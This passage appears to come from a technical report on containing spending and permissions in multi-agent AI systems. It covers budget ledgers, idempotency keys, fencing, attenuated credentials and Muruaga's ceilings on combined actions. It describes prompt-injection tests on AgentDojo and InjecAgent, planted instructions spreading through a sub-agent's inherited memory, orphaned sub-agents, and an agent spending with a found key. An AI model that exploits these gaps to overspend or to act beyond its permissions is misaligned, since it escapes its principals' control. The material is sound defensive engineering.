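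In step 3, the program quarantines the money before sending the request because it could crash between the two. If it does, the money stays blocked until the gateway confirms that no request arrived. If the program sent the request first, a crash could leave a real payment that was not charged to the budget.

A worker can use less than it reserved. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a worker reserves $10 and three paid calls, but the receipt shows $7.30 and one call, so the worker gets back $2.70 and two calls. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing, and the software rejects a later receipt for $8.20 because it conflicts with the first.

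### Six states that add up to the budget

At any moment, each unit of budget is in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Budget in transit has left one agent's balance but has not yet reached another's. Committed budget has been spent, and forfeited budget has been written off by an administrator. Like the conservation rule, the equation applies to each resource separately.

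With the remedy in place, the two-payment example goes like this:

| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal approves two payments | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The planner sends each worker a share | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The workers accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
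| A reserves its payment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The planner stops waiting for A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A's receipt arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The timeout does not refund A's unit, so B cannot spend it. If no receipt arrives, an administrator can move the unit to the forfeited column, where it stays even if evidence turns up later.

The equation alone wouldn't have exposed the original mistake. After the early refund, the record would show one available unit and one committed, and after B's second payment, two committed. Both rows add up to two, but the workers made three payments. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real payment to match exactly one charged reservation. With both rules, the agents' spending plus the maximum cost of their uncertain payments never exceeds the budget.

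### What counts as proof that nothing happened

Zhu and Wang allow the budget for a payment that may have left the worker's program to be returned only with a certificate from the gateway. Each share has a generation number, and the gateway can install a *fence*, which makes it refuse new requests carrying an old number. The fence doesn't cancel a request the gateway has already accepted, so the certificate has to establish both that the fence is in place and that the gateway never accepted the payment.

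*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has much the same rule. It releases a reservation if the request certainly never started. If the request may have started, the outcome stays unknown. Neither a timeout nor the death of the process counts as evidence that nothing happened.

For some resources, confirming that a process has died can be enough to justify returning what it borrowed. *SkillEffect* (2026) describes tools that borrow fixed amounts of computer memory. In 54 deliberately caused crashes, the software confirmed that the borrowing process had died before returning the memory. This check works for memory because a dead process can't use it, but a payment sent before the process died can still go through.

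Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests, when late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting up to an hour succeeded in only 84%. Li notes that few services document a maximum delay, so a designer should treat a timeout as proof only with services that do.

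### Retrying with the same key

An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting twice. If A retries with its original key, the service pays at most once, and the retry uses the unit that A has already quarantined. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

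The software should therefore choose the key, because a model's choice can depend on irrelevant wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly all 40 times.

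The software should give each approved purchase its own key rather than derive the key from the content of a request. A second order for the same $96 chair may be a mistaken repeat or a chair for another employee. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that matching by content would have caught every harmful action in about half of the harmful recoveries they found. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched actions that the task required.

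A key prevents the same payment from happening twice, but it doesn't prevent the overspending in Zhu and Wang's example. B's second payment is a different purchase with its own key, so the service won't reject it as a duplicate. Only the budget record can show that the money may already have been spent on something else.

### Sub-agents with two parents

In a tree, every share of the budget comes from one parent, so one subtraction keeps the record correct. Real tasks often have joins, where a sub-agent uses the work of several others. For example, a reviewer might read reports from a researcher and an analyst and receive budget from both.

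Suppose the planner numbers its dollars from 1 to 60 and gives 1–30 to the researcher and 31–60 to the analyst. If the researcher passes dollars 21–30 to the reviewer and the analyst passes 51–60, the reviewer has $20. But if the reviewer receives two reports that both refer to dollars 21–30, it has only $10, and software that added the two amounts would create an extra $10. Zhu and Wang's proof treats every unit of budget as a distinct item like this, although a real program could store ranges instead.

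The software can handle a join safely in three ways. It can keep the two shares separate and charge each purchase to one of them. It can merge them if one database controls both, after checking that they don't overlap and that neither has a payment outstanding. Or it can transfer both to one database, wait for confirmation, and merge them there.

In the simplest design, the planner gives the reviewer its own share of the budget. The reviewer can then read both reports without receiving budget from either author, so no merge is needed.

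### Shares for branches that lose contact

Suppose two groups of sub-agents lose contact with each other when their shared budget has one unassigned write to a live system left. If each group must be able to use the write without asking anyone, each will approve the first request it gets. Neither can check whether the other has already approved one, so together they may make two writes. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this if isolated groups must be able to spend the same unassigned unit. To prevent a second write, somebody has to assign the remaining write in advance, or at least one group has to refuse requests for it.

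Databases have used this method for decades. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter stored as several copies, each holding rights to reduce it. Each copy adds the rights it receives and subtracts those it uses or sends elsewhere. A copy that starts with five rights, receives two, passes on one and uses four has two left. An operation fails if its copy has too few rights, even if other copies have plenty.

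Dividing a budget in advance can leave part of it unused. Suppose four groups split 20 writes equally and then lose contact. One needs nine writes and the others need two each, for a total of 15. The first group has to stop after five, while the other three still hold nine unused writes between them. A central count would let the first group continue as long as it had a connection, but a group without one couldn't write at all.

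Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget by expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places, and moving budget before a planned disconnection. If the connection fails during a transfer, the amount stays in transit and neither side can spend it. A single record then determines whether the receiver accepted the transfer or the sender cancelled it, so they can't both end up with the budget.

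### Cancelled parents and orphaned sub-agents

Cancelling an agent doesn't reliably cancel its work. *Airlock* (2026) compares how cancellation works in several agent frameworks and in A2A, a protocol that agents use to exchange tasks.

| System | What can continue after a cancellation |
|---|---|
| A2A | The task itself, because "success is not guaranteed" |
| AutoGen | The current message, and tools that block the program while they run |
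| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tools that block the program; others stop the next time they wait for something |
| Semantic Kernel | The current message, and agents that have already received messages |

A planner can take back only the money that a cancelled sub-agent has neither spent nor reserved. If a sub-agent has spent $10 of its $50 share and has a $15 payment outstanding, the $15 stays charged and the planner can take back the remaining $25 immediately, provided the sub-agent can no longer spend it.

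A sub-agent becomes an orphan if it keeps running after its parent stops. With a divided budget, it can spend only what is left of its share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that planners pass a shutdown on to their sub-agents, that every agent have a time limit in case the message doesn't arrive, and that the platform cap the resources agents can use. A time limit eventually stops an orphan from starting new payments, but it can't determine what happened to payments already sent.

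OpenClaw passes an explicit cancellation down the whole tree. If a user resets a conversation and some sub-agents don't stop, the program reports a failure and keeps the conversation, so the user can see which tasks remain and try again. A planner that is reclaiming budget should likewise keep its records until its sub-agents have stopped, because those records show which shares are still in use.

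A restarted planner could make the same mistake if it loses track of its orphans. Suppose it has given sub-agents $60 of its $100 when it crashes. If it kept its balance only in memory and restarts with $100, the orphans and the new sub-agents could together spend $160. If the balance is stored in a database, the planner restarts with the remaining $40.

### Restarted workers

When a worker appears to have crashed, its replacement needs money, but the original may still be running behind a broken connection. Before funding the replacement, Zhu and Wang's software raises the share's generation number and installs the fence at the gateway, so the old worker can't start a payment even if it comes back. Changing only the budget database wouldn't be enough, because the old worker might send its request without checking the database.

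Next, the software has to resolve every outstanding payment before it moves the remaining budget to the replacement. In the $50 example, the replacement gets nothing while the outcome of the $15 payment is unknown. It then gets $28 (the free $25 plus the unspent $3) if a receipt shows that the payment was $12, $40 if the gateway proves that the payment never happened, or $25 if an administrator writes the payment off.

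A planner that can't wait could give the replacement a budget from its own reserve. The total stays within the root budget because the old share still counts against it.

A replacement sub-agent also has to inherit the record of outstanding payments. In OpenClaw, interrupted sub-agents resume in their old session after the program restarts, so they keep their history. But a model may still repeat a payment despite having its history, and the service can recognise the repeat only by a stored key. OpenClaw also stops recovering a sub-agent automatically after several recoveries in quick succession, which prevents an endless cycle of crashes and retries.

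### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

Zhu and Wang first used *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible order of events in a small version of a system. Their main model had two units of budget and two agents, and included timeouts, crashes and late payments. The program reached 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When Zhu and Wang allowed refunds after a timeout, the program quickly found a sequence of events that broke the rules.

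In a smaller model that tested joins, the correct version passed, but a deliberately broken version that merged outdated records without checking for overlap produced eight claims on four units. Because both models are small, the argument that the result holds for larger systems depends on the mathematical proof.

The researchers also built a prototype with one program for the budget and another for the gateway, each with its own database. They ran ten scenarios and killed a program nine times, including just before and just after it saved important changes. A separate checker found no violations. It detected the fault when the researchers restored the early refund.

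The prototype is good evidence that the protocol can recover from crashes at these points. The tests didn't cover joins or transfers between databases, and they didn't use real language models or a real payment provider. The researchers work for Accentrust, a company that develops agent-governance technology, and they haven't released the code.

### CapLease, a simpler alternative

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, limits how often agents can carry out an action that a user has confirmed. Suppose a user approves one $500 transfer. The software issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. If the agent asks again and receives a new token, it can send another $500 without using either token twice. CapLease prevents this by recording the user's approval and matching a second request to the same record.

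Each permitted execution is a slot that moves from *issued* to *prepared* to *committed*. Only one agent can prepare a slot, and every retry uses the same key. A user can revoke an issued slot, but a prepared one never becomes available again. In the two-payment example, A's slot would stay prepared after the timeout, so B couldn't use it. When an agent delegates the action, the sub-agent's allowance comes out of the parent's.

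Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the system at twelve different points across 12,000 test runs. They found no excess execution when the service ignored requests with repeated keys, but found duplicates when it didn't. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so a designer can get this protection from a database without adopting CapLease's tokens.

CapLease suits actions that somebody can specify in advance, such as five named transfers. It is less suited to a budget of $500 to spend on whatever the task needs, because a sub-agent can't change the approved action. CapLease also relies on one consistent record of approvals. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead lets disconnected groups spend their own shares and lets a sub-agent combine shares from several parents.

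### What the gateway has to guarantee

Zhu and Wang's limit covers only payments that go through the gateway. An agent that finds credentials for a paid account can still spend money that the budget record doesn't show. The gateway also has to enforce each payment's maximum cost, store keys, and report reliably on past requests.

Many outside services don't offer all this, and the gateway can't make up for it. If it forwards an order to a supplier that doesn't recognise keys or answer queries, and the reply gets lost, the gateway can't determine whether the order went through any more than the worker could.

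| What the service provides | What the software can do after a lost reply |
|---|---|
| It ignores repeats, refuses outdated requests and reports past outcomes | Charge the actual cost, or release the money on proof |
| It sends receipts but may act twice on a repeated request | Keep the money charged until a receipt arrives, perhaps forever |
| It provides nothing beyond the agent's own report | Keep the budget records consistent, but not guarantee actual spending |

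For cheap model calls, a designer may reasonably choose a weaker rule. If 50 calls time out in a run and each could cost at most eight cents, refunding them all risks overspending by up to $4, which the designer can cover by lowering the limit by $4.

Large purchases need the strict rule, which can block most of a budget. If a $400 order from a $500 budget gets no reply, the agents have $100 left until somebody finds out what happened. The principal can approve another $400 to keep the work going, but should know that both orders may go through and total spending may reach $900.

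## Passing down permissions as well as budgets

A budget limits how much a sub-agent can spend, but not which files and systems it can reach. In the market study, the sub-agent that buys data needs to search suppliers' catalogues and place an order. It doesn't need to read the company's contracts, even if the planner can. The usual rule is *attenuation*, under which an agent may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a stricter version, in which an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the access that part requires.

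### The overlap rule

In the model that Muruaga published in August 2026, a sub-agent gets the overlap of two sets:

sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions its role needs

Suppose a planner may search catalogues, read contracts and place orders. It launches a sub-agent in the role of data buyer, which covers searching catalogues, placing orders and updating the company's accounts. The sub-agent may search and order, because both its parent and its role allow this. It can't read contracts, because its role doesn't allow it, or update the accounts, because its parent can't. Software outside the model works out this overlap separately for resources, types of action and classes of data. The sub-agent is also bound by all of its parent's prohibitions and all those of its own role.

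Attenuation doesn't guarantee narrow permissions, since a planner can comply by passing on everything it has. The system also needs a way to decide which permissions each job requires. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) derives these from the user's request. A small model compares the request with descriptions of all the available permissions and selects the closest matches, up to a fixed number. Agents can narrow that set further but can't exceed it. On systems with more than 3,100 possible operations, the method found every permission a request needed about 90% of the time. It also gave agents 99.5% fewer unnecessary permissions than passing on everything the user had. In the remaining cases, agents would lack a permission they need, so they must have a way to request it.

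Many frameworks leave it to the developer to narrow a sub-agent's permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in way to do this in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, tie a credential to one server but don't narrow it as it passes from one agent to the next.

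Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who took over a sub-agent could reach all 8,100 if the parent had passed on its own credential, but only 1.5 on average if the sub-agent had a credential for its job alone. The size of the gap mostly reflects how they built the simulation, and they both work for a company that sells such controls. Still, they are right that the possible damage grows with the company's systems when agents share a credential, but depends on the job when each credential is narrow.

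### Valid permissions can exceed the budget

Attenuation limits each sub-agent's permissions to those of its parent, but it doesn't limit what sibling sub-agents can do in total. If a planner has $50 left, it can permit two sub-agents to spend $50 each. Both permissions are valid because neither exceeds the planner's, but together they allow $100 of spending. A copied ceiling has the same weakness because it is attenuation applied to money.

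The AIP credentials that carry a maximum in dollars are a good example. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds each credential, or token, as a chain of signed blocks. The first block sets the permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum depth. Each agent that delegates adds a block with narrower terms and a stated purpose. One of his examples has three levels:

| Holder of the token | Permitted tools | Spending ceiling |
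|---|---|---|
| Planner | All, and it may delegate | $5.00 |
| Research analyst | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| Short-lived sub-agent | Search | $0.10 |

A service that receives the token can check the whole chain without contacting the system that issued it, usually in under a millisecond. In 100 tests, agents tried to add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry time, and the software rejected every attempt.

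But the token doesn't show what its holder has already spent, and AIP leaves that count to the software running the agents. Without that count, the short-lived sub-agent could make 100 searches at two cents each and spend $2 on a ten-cent token. The analyst could also launch 100 such sub-agents. Even if each kept to its ten cents, together they could spend $10, twice the planner's ceiling. AIP's depth limit wouldn't prevent this, since all 100 would be at the same level.

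An agent can add a final block that records its actual cost, but this is optional, comes after the spending, and relies on the agent's own report. Prakash's software also rejected all 600 attacks in a wider test, including forged and expired tokens. None of the attacks used valid tokens that together overspent the budget, so the test doesn't show whether the software keeps total spending within its limit.

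For the reason Zhu and Wang give, a token alone cannot establish who may spend the last dollar. The software that makes the payment therefore has to check the token, to confirm that the sub-agent may buy data, and a running balance, to confirm that there is money left. The token's ceiling can still cap one sub-agent's spending if the software also tracks how much that sub-agent has spent.

### Six ceilings that can only fall

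Muruaga puts permissions and budgets into one signed record for each session. The record sets six ceilings, which the agents can't change and which may fall but never rise as work passes down a chain:

- the number of levels of delegation
- the total potential damage, which he calls the *blast radius*
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combining of actions across different domains
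- the computing cost

To measure potential damage, Muruaga gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. The number of people or systems affected and the difficulty of undoing the harm each count for 40% of the score, and the sensitivity of the data counts for 20%. He gives a calendar entry 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score is no higher than what remains of the agent's ceiling.

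Suppose the planner has a ceiling of 1.0 and changes a calendar entry, which uses 0.14 and leaves 0.86. It can still open a customer record but can no longer access the database. By default, each level's ceiling is 70% of the one above, so a sub-agent starts with 0.70. It also inherits the planner's used 0.14, which leaves it 0.56. That is enough to edit the shared document but not to open the customer record.

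Muruaga's theorem that no agent can reach more than the one above it follows from these rules. A sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and its count of past use starts at least as high, so it can't have more left. The proof fails if the count restarts at zero for the sub-agent. For example, if the planner had used 0.80 of its 1.0 ceiling, it would have 0.20 left and couldn't edit the shared document, but a sub-agent starting from zero would have 0.70 left and could edit it.

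The theorem covers only a single chain, so siblings can together exceed the planner's ceiling. Suppose the planner changes the calendar entry, which uses 0.14, and then launches three sub-agents, each with 0.56 left. Each sub-agent edits a different team document, which uses 0.40. No sub-agent has exceeded its limit and the theorem holds along all three chains, but the session's total is 0.14 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.34, above the planner's ceiling of 1.0.

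A shared counter prevents this. The first edit raises the count to 0.54, which leaves only 0.16 for the other two sub-agents, so the software refuses their edits. Muruaga's design suits such a counter because software outside the agents tracks what they use. But the theorem requires only that each child start from its parent's count. A designer who implemented only that would limit each branch separately but not the session as a whole.

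The 70% rule can also be too tight for deep trees. Three levels below the planner, the ceiling is 0.34, so a sub-agent there couldn't edit even one team document.

### Permissions that are harmful only in combination

Suppose one sub-agent reads confidential contracts and reports to the planner, while another sends emails to suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, and neither sub-agent has both. But if the planner copies part of the report into the second sub-agent's instructions, confidential terms may end up in an email. Narrower permissions for each sub-agent wouldn't prevent this, because the planner passes the information between them. No single action breaks a rule, as when someone splits a purchase to stay below an approval threshold.

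Muruaga's remedy is a list of action types that agents cannot combine in the same session. The software records every type of action the agents take and checks each new request against that history. If the list pairs reading confidential files with sending outside messages, no agent in the session can email a supplier after any agent has read a contract. Some leaks take three or more steps without including a forbidden pair, so the list can also include ordered sequences. In the domains Muruaga tested, three to nine pairs and up to eight sequences were enough.

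He proves that the rule prevents every prohibited outcome if the list is complete and stays fixed during the session, and if the software checks one action at a time. Parallel sub-agents can easily break the last condition, for example when a request to read a contract arrives at the same time as another sub-agent's request to send an email. As with a shared balance, the software has to check the history and update it in a single step.

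The rule is also crude, because it depends on types of action, not on what a message contains. After one sub-agent has read a contract, another can't email a different supplier even about a delivery date. The principal can allow a specific pair of actions before the session starts, but this removes the protection for that pair. Splitting the work into two sessions also avoids the block, but is safe only if nothing confidential passes between them.

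### How well Muruaga's rules worked

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker tries to misuse agents as they do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. To show what the rules would stop once an attacker controlled the model, his test software inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than trying to trick the model into taking it.

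| Aim of the attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data, or money in the banking tasks | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Tampering, for example with calendars or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 609 attacks, 18 still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the list lacked the necessary pair. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The rules also can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. Among InjecAgent's attacks that cause harm directly, 60.4% still worked.

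The protection made the agents less useful. In tests on 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks they completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those actions outright. With approvals, the share fell by 13 points for Slack tasks but did not change for travel tasks.

These results may make the design look better than it is, since Muruaga wrote the rules for each domain himself and corrected faults in them before the final runs. They also don't show that the rule about combinations is essential. Progent, a system that controls an agent's tools through written policies, let no attacks through in the domains where he compared the two, and its agents completed slightly more tasks. The results better support the conclusion that permissions should be enforced outside the model.

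AgentDojo also uses one agent at a time. Muruaga tested delegation separately in 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, and all of them ended as he expected. The situations he lists don't include sibling agents working in parallel, where a shared counter and a shared history matter most.

### Inherited memory and logins

Sub-agents can also receive memory and access that nobody meant to give them. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined the agent programs OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. In the version of OpenClaw they tested, a sub-agent could start with its parent's full context, including the chat history, and almost all the available tools, whatever its job. An instruction meant for the main agent remained active in a sub-agent with an unrelated task. An instruction that an attacker plants in a parent's memory can therefore spread to sub-agents launched afterwards.

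Cai and colleagues found the same weaknesses with models from five other companies, so the cause was the program rather than a particular model. Hermes and Agent Zero give sub-agents a narrower starting context, but neither enforces a list of permitted tools for each role.

Inherited memory can also go out of date. If a user corrects the parent after it launches a sub-agent, the sub-agent may keep using the old information. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each sub-agent's tools at launch according to its role, and a filter that passes on only the parts of memory suitable for that role. They add a shared log of withdrawn information, which the sub-agent checks before relying on what it inherited. The filter works only if the memory is labelled correctly, a problem they leave for future work.

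OpenClaw's documentation from October 2026 describes stricter rules for memory. A sub-agent's access to private memory now depends on a recorded link to its parent's session, and it loses that access if somebody resets the parent. But every sub-agent can still fall back on a shared set of login profiles, and no setting turns this off. If one of those profiles gives access to a paid account, a sub-agent with a $5 budget might be able to charge the account directly, much as the Codex session did with the key it found. A designer should keep such logins out of the shared set or make every payment go through software that checks the budget.

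Permissions can also outlast the principal's approval. An OpenClaw sub-agent keeps a copy of the tool policy that applied to the person who requested it. Later changes to that person's policy don't affect the copy, although current general restrictions do apply. A sub-agent that runs for hours therefore needs checks after launch, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after hand-offs, delays and retries.

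### When a sub-agent gets too little

The main argument for broad inheritance is that narrow sub-agents fail because they lack context or tools. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) summarises a session with Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It compares splitting a coding task between agents to a game of telephone, in which critical information gets lost.

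*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes how a planner may know the exact field names that a program has to use but leave them out of its instructions to the coding sub-agent, which then writes a program that doesn't work. Planners also fail to pass on domain rules and test conditions. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) found that models writing instructions for sub-agents both add material meant for other roles and omit background that the sub-agent needs for its own role.

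Passing on everything also causes problems. Cognition has built a version of Devin that delegates to other copies, and it gives each copy a fresh context and a narrow task because accumulated context makes the work worse. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured this effect with four small models. The study gave every sub-agent enough evidence to solve its task and varied what else it inherited.

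| What the sub-agent received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The evidence only | 71.5% |
| The evidence, a useful conclusion and 32 copies of an outdated one | 73.7% |
| The evidence and the useful conclusion | 94.8% |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the useful conclusion themselves. The results also varied by model, which the averages don't show. The two larger models did 13 to 15 points better with the full context than with the evidence alone, and removing the outdated copies added only another 2 to 3 points. For a capable model, security and the cost of reading a long history are therefore stronger objections to full inheritance than outdated copies are. Even the larger models, however, followed the outdated conclusion at least 90% of the time when it came without the current one.

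A planner can give a sub-agent more context without giving it more authority. For example, it can tell the coding sub-agent the field names without giving it access to the confidential files that contain them. A sub-agent that lacks a tool can ask for it, as in Feng and colleagues' system, and the software can grant the request if the parent has that permission and the principal's rules allow it.

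Software needs to enforce restrictions even when the instructions state them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a rule can weaken as agents pass work along, for example when a summary turns an order to stop into a caveat. If nobody may contact a supplier before the legal team approves, the planner should tell the sub-agent so, but the email software also has to block messages to the supplier until the team approves.
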